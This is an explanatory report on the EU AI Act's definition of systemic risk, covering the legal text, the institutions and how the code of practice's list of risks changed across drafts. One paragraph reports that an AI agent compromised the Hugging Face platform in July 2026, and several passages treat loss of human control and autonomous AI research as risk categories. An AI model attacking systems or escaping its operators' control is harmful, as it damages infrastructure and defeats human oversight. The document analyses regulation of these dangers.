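# Who defines systemic risk under the EU AI Act: the law, the code of practice and the list of risks

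## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules cover AI systems with a particular use, such as software that sorts job applications, but one chapter covers the large models that companies use to build many such systems. Developers of the most capable models must look for and reduce "systemic risks", a legal term that roughly means large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities.

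Article 55 of the AI Act requires a company that sells access to a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk in Europe to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Act's articles and annexes do not list these risks. They define systemic risk in general terms and refer to codes of practice. A code of practice is a voluntary document in which independent experts, after consulting companies and other interested parties, set out concrete steps a provider can take to show that it meets its duties under the Act. The code for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, lists the risks.

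Lawmakers did write lists for other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and Annex III sets out eight areas, such as biometrics and education, in which an AI system can count as high-risk. Gustavo Gil Gasiola writes in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, that bans and high-risk uses can be looked up in a list, while systemic risk requires judging what effects a model could have. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, as these models drew growing attention.

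### Models, systems and providers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The legal definition mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data as one typical way to make such a model. In self-supervised training, the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without people labelling each example. The definition applies however the company distributes the model. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Verfassungsblog gives GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Mistral as examples of general-purpose models.

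The European Commission explains that a model becomes an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In a chatbot, for example, the model is the network that produces the answers, and the system also includes the login page and text box. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that can take actions such as calling other software. Agents typically contain at least one general-purpose model, so the rules for models apply to agents through that model.

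"Wide range" and "significant generality" are hard to measure, and the European Commission has issued guidelines with a rough numerical test. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Training a model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers it adjusts as it learns) on a large dataset takes about 10^23 of them. The test is only an indication, because a model above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines also do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

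The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider does not need an office in the EU. Offering the model through a programming interface, a download or a cloud service counts as placing it on the market. So does using it in an internal process that is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

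In the Commission's reading, a firm that adapts another developer's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the adaptation would have to take more than 10^25, which very few firms could afford. In practice, the duties therefore nearly always stay with the original developer.

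### The two levels of duty

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, which are largely about paperwork and copyright. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

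Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, but the copyright policy and the public summary are still required. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so providers of open models in that category have the same duties as providers of closed ones.

Article 55 covers that upper level and adds four duties to those in Article 53. Nearly everything else in this subject depends on its short first paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

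Under point (a), a provider must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must document the results.

Point (b) is the duty from the example above, to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. These risks may stem from the model's development, release or use.

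Point (c) requires the provider to track and document serious incidents, and to report the relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these models). Where appropriate, the provider must also inform national authorities.

Point (d) requires the provider to secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The European Commission names theft and misuse among the things to prevent.

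The missing list affects some of these duties more than others. A company can secure its servers or set up a channel for incident reports without first deciding what counts as a systemic risk, although the "adequate" level of security presumably depends on how much damage a thief could do with the model. It cannot start evaluating the model or assessing its risks until it has decided which risks count, because it has to know which tests to build. A test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent has very little in common with a test of whether it resists its operators' attempts to switch it off.

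Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development, in July 2026. Experts saw two familiar dangers in the incident, loss of control over advanced AI and the use of models for cyberattacks. Both could plausibly count as "systemic risk", and both are among the four risks that the code specifies, but Article 55 mentions neither.

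### How a model enters the upper level

A general-purpose model belongs to the upper level if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and the Commission can also place a model in the upper level by decision.

The presumption applies when the total computation used for training is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model. Once a model meets this threshold, or the provider knows that it will, the provider must tell the Commission promptly, and within two weeks at most. In the same notice, the provider may argue that the model, despite its size, does not match the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the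 extra duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that does not comply while waiting for an answer may have been in breach since then.

The second route is designation. The Commission can place a model in the upper level, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisers, if it finds that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones or has an impact on the same scale. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered end users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, a provider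 can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after designation and must give new and detailed reasons. Under the same article, the Commission must publish a list of the models in the upper level and keep it up to date.

The Act provides for a list of models, not of risks. Size, reach and general ability are enough to place a model in the upper level, without anyone having to name a particular harm it might cause. The provider considers particular harms only afterwards, in its risk assessment.

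Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dated from 2023 and which tens of models would probably pass within months. The Commission had not committed to doing so. Later that year, lawmakers amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments deferred the dates for high-risk systems and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers. The threshold remains 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026.

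Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so without new legislation, through a delegated act, which is a binding measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. It is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Training runs have grown, so a fixed figure covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it, or at least to use designation more. The definition also compares a model with the best ones of the day, so a model can in principle drop out of the upper level when its rivals improve, even though it is as dangerous as before.

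### The institutions

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. It is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, and the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the office's tasks, which include drawing up codes of practice with AI developers and scientists and investigating possible infringements. The same office therefore helps write the codes that add detail to the law and supervises the companies that rely on them.

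The AI Office is small for that job. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget.

According to the European Commission, the AI Board has one representative from each member state, one of the states provides the chair, and the AI Office serves as the secretariat. The Board advises and coordinates but does not enforce the rules on models.

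The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities. The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the upper level. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel and can lead to an investigation or to designation. If a third of its members approve, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse the request.

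The panel was in place only after providers' duties had applied for ten months, when the code with its list of risks was almost a year old. During those ten months, the Commission could designate a model only on its own initiative. On 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

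### The timetable

The rules took effect in stages.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

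Providers had only 23 days between the publication of the code and the start of their duties. But the European Commission announced that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. After that year ended, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

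The date by which a model must comply still depends on when it was released. A company that put a model on the EU market in July 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply. If the company had released it in September 2025, the duties would have applied from the first day, and since August 2026 the Commission could have fined the company for failing to meet them.

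## What the Act says about systemic risk and why it gives no list

The Commission can now fine a company for failing to assess its systemic risks, but the only binding description of those risks is one sentence in the Act's definitions, Article 3(65). The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has "a significant impact on the Union market" and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

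Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A small chance of an enormous disaster can therefore count, and so can near-certain moderate harm to a great many people. The rest of the definition of systemic risk narrows which risks qualify, but nearly every phrase in it is open to interpretation.

### High-impact capabilities, a moving standard

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The definition does not specify a test score or any particular ability, such as writing working malware.

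Read literally, "most advanced" would cover only the best model in the world and any that tie with it. The phrase must therefore mean a group of models, but the Act has no rule for how far behind the best model another can be and still belong to the group. The presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations avoids this problem when deciding which models belong to the upper level. It doesn't help decide which abilities a risk has to be specific to, because it is based on the computation that went into a model, not on what the model can do.

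The Act also leaves unclear which models set the standard. Since it excludes models still in research or development, the standard is presumably the best model on the market, even when a laboratory has a better one it has not released.

The standard rises as models improve, because the comparison is with the best models of the day. Suppose that this year only the best models can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. That ability is high-impact, and the risk is clearly specific to it. Two years later, cheap models can do the same. The virus is as dangerous as before and more people can get help growing it, but the ability no longer sets the most advanced models apart, so the risk is arguably no longer systemic in the legal sense.

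Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) call this the "moving target problem" in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Under what they think is the prevailing reading of the Act, a risk that is about the same in advanced and less advanced models is not systemic, however high it is. They add that the definition becomes unclear whenever progress stalls, because it is then hard to tell which models are the most advanced.

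The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a 2025 question-and-answer page, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Commission expects the set of covered models to change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts, and it treats this change as intended. The point about adaptation is reasonable for some dangers, such as cyberattacks, because a new ability to find software flaws is less useful to an attacker once companies have used it to repair their own products. The point is much weaker for biological weapons, where there may be no equivalent of a software patch. A relative standard still has a clear advantage over a fixed list of abilities because it can cover an ability that nobody foresaw when the law was written.

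### The Union market, reach and the protected interests

The phrase "significant impact on the Union market" probably comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for its internal market. Hacker and colleagues describe two ways to read the phrase. If "market" means commerce, large-scale discrimination is hard to count as such an impact, because it violates people's dignity while its economic effect may be indirect or diffuse. They prefer to see the Union market as a space that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights as part of its structure, so that serious damage to those rights is also an impact on the market.

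The grammar gives this wider reading some support, since Article 3(65) describes a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, among other things. But Hacker and colleagues concede that the wording is not conclusive, because someone would still have to show the market impact separately. They also point out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis but does not require a market impact, so lawmakers could have left that condition out of the AI Act too.

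The Act gives no figure for what counts as "significant". In a paper discussed in the Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis finds a further difficulty in the similar phrases "high-impact" and "significant impact". The first concerns where a risk comes from and the second how far its effects extend, but readers can easily confuse them. A provider might then admit that a risk is significant and still argue that it is not systemic.

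The market impact can come from a model's reach instead of from harm to one of the five interests. The Act does not define reach either. In a study for the Commission, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy propose measuring it as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example through a chatbot or an image generator. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, they argue that even a model that is not advanced can harm society through large-scale use alone. This argument fits the word "reach" well but fits poorly with the opening of the Act's definition, which ties every systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

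A risk can also qualify through its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A provider must therefore assess a risk before any accident happens, though it may leave out harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The five interests are broad, and "society as a whole" could cover almost anything that the other four do not. Environmental damage is not listed separately, although the Act names environmental protection among its aims. Fundamental rights are listed, so a risk to them can be systemic, and any argument for leaving such a risk out has to rest on another part of the definition.

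### Spread across the value chain

The value chain runs from a model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. If a model misjudges certain job applicants, and forty recruitment firms have built their software on it, the error appears in all forty products. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical spread, in contrast to the horizontal spread among users that the Digital Services Act covers.

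This requirement excludes a fault that stays in one product. It is less clear how it applies to a harm that spreads outside the value chain, such as a contagious virus that one person creates with one chatbot. The definition probably covers this risk, because the dangerous ability spreads through the chain. Everyone with access to the model, or to a product built on it, can try to use that ability. The wording also requires only that the risk "can" spread in this way. A provider could still argue that the definition does not cover the risk, because the disease itself would spread from person to person.

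### The examples in recital 110

The Act gives examples of systemic risks in recital 110. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own and cannot override an article.

The first sentence of the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks that general-purpose models "could pose", including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The list is open because the risks "include, but are not limited to" these examples.

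A later sentence lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified":

- deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control over a model
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for instance where a model makes it easier to develop a weapon
- offensive cyber capabilities
- the use of tools to control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
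- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community

The recital clearly covers three of the four risks that the code specifies: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth, harmful manipulation, overlaps with disinformation, which the recital mentions. The recital also includes bias and privacy, which are not among the code's four risks.

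The recital also describes systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach". That suggests a matter of degree, whereas "specific to" sounds like a yes-or-no test. Much of the argument about the definition is about how to reconcile them.

### Is harmful bias "specific" to advanced models?

A hypothetical model ranks job applicants and gives lower marks to cover letters in a certain dialect. Its provider must assess systemic risks because the model is one of the most advanced on the market. If an older, much weaker model makes the same mistake, does the advanced model's provider have to treat the bias as a possible systemic risk?

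On a narrow reading, a risk is specific to advanced capabilities only if they cause it or make it considerably worse. Hacker and colleagues find it sensible to judge this by comparing levels of risk, using the Act's own definition of risk as probability combined with severity. If a weak model gives a would-be poisoner a little help and a strong one gives a great deal, the size of the difference makes the risk specific to the strong model. They find this more sensible than an extreme version of the narrow reading, in which a whole category of risk is excluded if weaker models pose it at all. That version would exclude nearly everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.

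If, hypothetically, both models wrongly mark down 5 in every 100 applicants who use the dialect, the bias is not specific to the advanced model. If the advanced model wrongly marks down 15 in 100 while the other stays at 5, there is a good case that it is. The narrow reading therefore does not rule bias out, but the answer depends on measurements and may differ between kinds of bias.

There is some evidence that bias can be related to a model's capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from a digital rights organisation, cites research which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against African-American English even as they get better at understanding it. But this research concerns one form of bias, and a model's size is only a rough proxy for the capabilities in Article 3(64).

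On a broad reading, the advanced model's bias counts even if the older model's is just as bad. The risk only has to come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, such as writing and judging text, even if weaker models have them too. The best argument for this reading is Recital 110, whose first sentence includes discriminatory content among the systemic risks that models could pose. It would be odd for lawmakers to give an example that their own definition excludes. Defenders of the narrow reading can reply that it doesn't exclude bias in every case, and that a risk a model "could pose" need not be one that it always poses.

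Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broad reading but conclude that it is wrong. The Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and to very large amounts of computation, which would make little sense if the term covered ordinary text generation. The reading that compares risk levels seems to fit the wording best. Oddly, though, it means a provider cannot dismiss bias until it has measured it and compared the result with other models, which is already a large part of a risk assessment.

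Reach complicates the comparison further. Suppose the two models are equally biased, but a thousand times as many employers use the advanced one. Each applicant faces the same chance of an unfair result, but the total harm is about a thousand times as great. CDT argues that scale of use should count in itself. The *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* study likewise treats model bias as an example of a systemic risk that becomes relevant when a model is widely used. Such a risk is hard to fit into the narrow reading, because the extra harm comes from the number of users and not from what the model can do.

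### Does the capability test also limit the risks?

The argument about bias is part of a larger one about the role of high-impact capabilities. Everyone agrees that these capabilities help decide which models belong to the upper level, but some dispute whether they also matter when the provider of such a model works out which risks to assess.

CDT objects to what it calls a "two-stage approach", in which a model first has to pass the threshold for systemic risk and then someone has to show that each particular risk relates to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT thinks the first step should be enough, because a model that passes it is likely to become the basis for many applications and so amplify existing risks. Eight of the Act's negotiators took the same side in March 2025. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) accused the drafters of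 the code of confusing the criteria for models with the risks themselves. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the drafters seem to have held instead that risks to human rights are not among the main ones stemming from high-impact capabilities.

The plain wording supports the drafters' reading. Article 3(65) defines the risk, not the model, and its definition includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Those words would be unnecessary there if the capability test only selected models. Recital 111 also states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

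The European Commission reads the definition in a similar way. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, a provider that rebuts the presumption of high-impact capabilities has also shown that its model presents no systemic risks. The Commission's reason is that such risks are specific to those capabilities. This doesn't quite settle which risks count when a model does have high-impact capabilities.

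The strict view is hard to reconcile with the second route into the upper level. The Commission can designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not, and recital 111 mentions "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high capabilities. The Commission could therefore designate a mediocre model that 200 million Europeans use every day, and its provider would then have to assess systemic risks. But if every systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the model has none, the provider has nothing to assess. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that, so "specific" must have a looser meaning, at least for models designated for their reach.

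CDT's other textual argument is weaker. Providers in the upper level must report serious incidents, which under Article 3(49) include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. CDT infers that lawmakers wanted these providers to deal with risks to rights in general. However, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, and a provider may well have to report more kinds of harm than it has to look for beforehand.

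Hacker and colleagues think the Act itself is at fault because it uses the concept of systemic risk both to describe a danger and to decide which providers have duties under Article 55. They would define systemic risk by the harm it can do and state separately which providers have those duties. A computation threshold would then be a good way to spare small companies or to concentrate the Commission's staff on the most likely sources of trouble, and it would no longer imply that weaker models cannot cause systemic harm. Hacker and colleagues think weaker models clearly can, and give the example of image models, much less capable than the most advanced ones, that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others.

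Whether the model's provider had to consider bias would matter less if the rules for high-risk systems dealt with the biased hiring tool, but CDT argues that those rules leave gaps. The company that sells the hiring tool must examine its own training data for bias, but this duty does not apply to the developer of the underlying model unless the two are the same company. The seller must also manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through its own system's design or by giving users technical information. It may be unable to reduce bias that comes from another company's model.

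### How the task reached a code

The definition is so open that someone had to decide which risks it covers. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, so the question did not arise. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the proposal was still being negotiated, and both of the EU's lawmaking bodies added rules in response.

The Council, which represents the national governments, wanted to extend the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems once the Commission adopted an implementing act to that effect. The European Parliament preferred to write duties for "foundation models", then the usual term, directly into the law. It also wanted the AI Office to hold a regular dialogue with developers about good practice. Neither body proposed codes of practice.

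In autumn 2023, the Parliament and the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, worked on a tiered plan with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the plan included adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards. They negotiated in trilogues, which are closed talks between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

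Germany, France and Italy then turned against the plan. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes this as a U-turn under pressure from their domestic AI companies, and Verfassungsblog names Aleph Alpha and Mistral among them. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments circulated a joint "non-paper", an informal document setting out a negotiating position, on 18 November.

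Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argues mainly that risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. For foundation models, the three governments rejected "un-tested norms" and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document on what a model can do, its limits and how the developer has tested it. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but lawmakers could add them if developers repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the problem.

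Negotiators agreed on the Act three weeks after the paper circulated. The final text contains codes but is otherwise far from what the three governments wanted.

| Point | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Role of codes | Take the place of new legal duties for the time being | Show how to meet legal duties |
| Tiers | One level for all foundation models | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
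| Sanctions | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |
| Systemic risk | Not mentioned | Defined in Article 3(65), with the types left to a code |

The last row matters most here. The governments wanted codes of conduct for transparency and security, but did not suggest that a code should decide which large-scale risks the law covers. That task is in Article 56, which sets out what the AI Office and the AI Board "shall aim to ensure" that codes contain. Point (c) of the second paragraph, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, is "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level ...". In the European Commission's *Recital 116*, codes of practice "should help to establish a risk taxonomy", a classification of the risks.

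This wording is fairly cautious. Identifying types of systemic risk is less than defining it, and Article 3(65) remains the definition whatever a code contains. While the experts were still drafting, the Commission stated on its questions page that the code should not define the Act's key concepts. "Help to establish" also suggests that lawmakers did not expect a code to be final. But the definition is so open that whoever identifies the types also decides much of what it means in practice. For example, a drafter has to choose a reading of "specific" before deciding whether to list bias.

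### Why lawmakers left the list to a code

The trilogues have no public record, so nobody outside them can say for certain who proposed codes of practice or why. People commonly cite expertise, the speed of the technology, scientific uncertainty and political deadlock. The documents support some of these reasons better than others.

Expertise is the explanation with the best support in the text. According to recital 116, the AI Office should work with national authorities, and could consult scientists, civil society and others, so that codes "reflect the state of the art" and take account of "a diverse set of perspectives". Lawmakers are generally not specialists in virology or computer security, so they would want outside help with a list. But this doesn't explain why the list should be in a voluntary document, since the Commission could have consulted the same people and then put the list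 in an annex. Lawmakers evidently thought the Commission capable of the job, because Article 56(9) allowed it to adopt binding common rules by implementing act if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, and these rules could cover the types of systemic risk.

The Act takes account of how fast the technology changes, but mostly in provisions that don't concern a list of risks. Recital 111 calls for the computation threshold to change with the technology, and Article 56(8) provides for the review and adaptation of codes. In its questions and answers on the finished code, updated in July 2026, the Commission mentions rapid change as a reason for periodic updates and plans a review at least every two years. No recital gives speed as the reason for leaving out a list of risks. That explanation is an inference, though a plausible one, since amending an EU law takes years. But lawmakers allowed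 the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act, which is faster, and they could have done the same for a list of risks.

The Act's deadlines were also tight. The duties for general-purpose models would apply only a year after the Act entered into force, and Article 56(9) required the codes of practice to be ready three months before that. A European technical standard would almost certainly have taken longer. The deadlines may have mattered as much to the negotiators as the pace of AI research, although no document confirms this.

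Recital 111 acknowledges scientific uncertainty by noting that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. The phrase "so far identified" in recital 110 also implies that more dangers may emerge. Researchers were still working out basic questions about these risks after the Act became law. Uuk and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), used the legal definition and recital 110's examples as search terms for a literature review. Carey (2025) counts thirteen main entries and fifty supporting factors in the resulting classification. Carey's article, *Regulating Uncertainty*, treats systemic risk in the Act as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models.

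Uncertainty on that scale is a good reason to avoid a closed list, but lawmakers could still have made a few risks compulsory and left room for others, much as they did with the open list in the Digital Services Act. They already had examples in recital 110. By putting these in a recital rather than an article, they kept the guidance but gave up most of its binding force. Uncertainty alone cannot explain that choice, because the examples would have been just as uncertain in an article.

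The remaining explanation is political deadlock, and the conflict itself is well documented. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quotes a Parliament official who called the joint paper "a declaration of war". Euractiv had already reported on 10 November that the opposition put the entire law at risk. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission responded with a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. A code of practice suited both sides because the Parliament could keep binding duties in the law, while the three governments could have the details set out in a flexible document that companies would help to write.

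The link between the joint paper and the codes is still an inference, though a strong one. Neither body's earlier position included codes, three of the largest member states asked for something similar in November, and codes were in the text the negotiators agreed in December. The evidence is thinner for the list of risks. The negotiators may have deliberately avoided an argument over which risks to name, or they may have had three weeks to finish a very long law and put the risks with everything else they had not settled.

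## How the list of risks changed from first draft to final code

The independent experts who had to identify the types of systemic risk began work in October 2024 and wrote three drafts before the final code. All four texts require a provider to assess cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. They differ on nearly every other risk, and the most heated argument was about discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights.

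CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. The second came out on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which also reports around 1,000 participating stakeholders. The opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February, but *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that the chairs wanted more time to consider the feedback and make the draft legally robust.

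### Four versions of the list

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six types of systemic risk. Four of them are in the final code, but automated AI research and large-scale discrimination were dropped from the list. Signatories would have had to treat all six as systemic, and could choose to identify further risks, such as major accidents or large-scale surveillance. The drafters also asked readers which risks they should add to the main list.

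The list shrank to five "selected" risks in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, because the drafters had moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed on the list. The draft also had a separate group of additional risks, including privacy infringements and harm to the environment, which signatories would commit to considering.

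Appendix 1 of the European Commission's third draft removed discrimination from the selected risks, leaving four. It also renamed the second group from "additional risks for consideration" to "other types of risks for potential consideration". Signatories had to assess a risk in this group only if it was specific to their model's high-impact capabilities and they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it.

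The final chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the four risks and renamed them "specified". It replaced the heading about potential consideration with five broad types of risk from Article 3(65) of the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories have to work from these types when they compile their list of possible systemic risks.

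In the table, "to consider" means a provider must think about the risk but may conclude it is not systemic for its model. "If foreseeable" refers to the condition in the third draft.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
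| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, as its own entry | Mandatory, within loss of human oversight | Mandatory, within loss of control | Mandatory, within loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | If foreseeable | To consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Absent, except as an open question | To consider | If foreseeable | To consider |
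| Privacy | Optional | To consider | If foreseeable | To consider |
| Environment | Optional | To consider | If foreseeable | To consider |

The table does not show how the entry on manipulation changed. In November it covered large-scale disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". In December the main example was election interference. By March the entry was about distorting people's behaviour, particularly over several turns of conversation, so that they make decisions they would not otherwise have made, causing significant harm on a large scale. Its examples were fraud, the manipulation of important decision-makers and the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity. Risks to democratic processes had moved to the second group. A model that fills the internet with plausible false claims before an election fits the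 November entry much better than the March one, which clearly covers a chatbot that persuades thousands of pensioners to give up their savings.

### Discrimination, AI research and sexual images

Discrimination was the only one of the six original entries to lose its mandatory status. The November entry was a single line about large-scale illegal discrimination. In December the drafters explained that they meant the widespread use of models in important automated decisions, and the spread of illegal patterns to many other products when developers build on a model. They excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. The biased hiring model from the previous section would have been a clear example, and its provider would have had to assess the bias without first comparing it with that of weaker models.

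In March, "risk to non-discrimination" became one example among many in the second group. "Discriminatory bias" stayed in another part of the appendix, as a tendency of models that can be a source of systemic risk. So a provider had to consider bias as a possible cause of one of the four selected risks, but did not always have to assess discrimination as a harm in itself.

Automated AI research remained a mandatory risk but was merged into the entry on loss of control. The drafters did not mention the merger when they explained the changes in December, but it changed what the risk covered. The November entry warned that automation could "greatly increase the pace of AI development", with unpredictable results. The March entry covered models that do research autonomously and so lead to new models with systemic risk that nobody has made safe. If a model made a laboratory's research ten times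 faster while obeying every instruction, the speed alone would have counted as a risk in November. Under the March entry, the provider could have argued that it had not lost control of anything. The subject has become more pressing since then, and recursive self-improvement was one of the two topics of the Scientific Panel's special meeting in October 2026.

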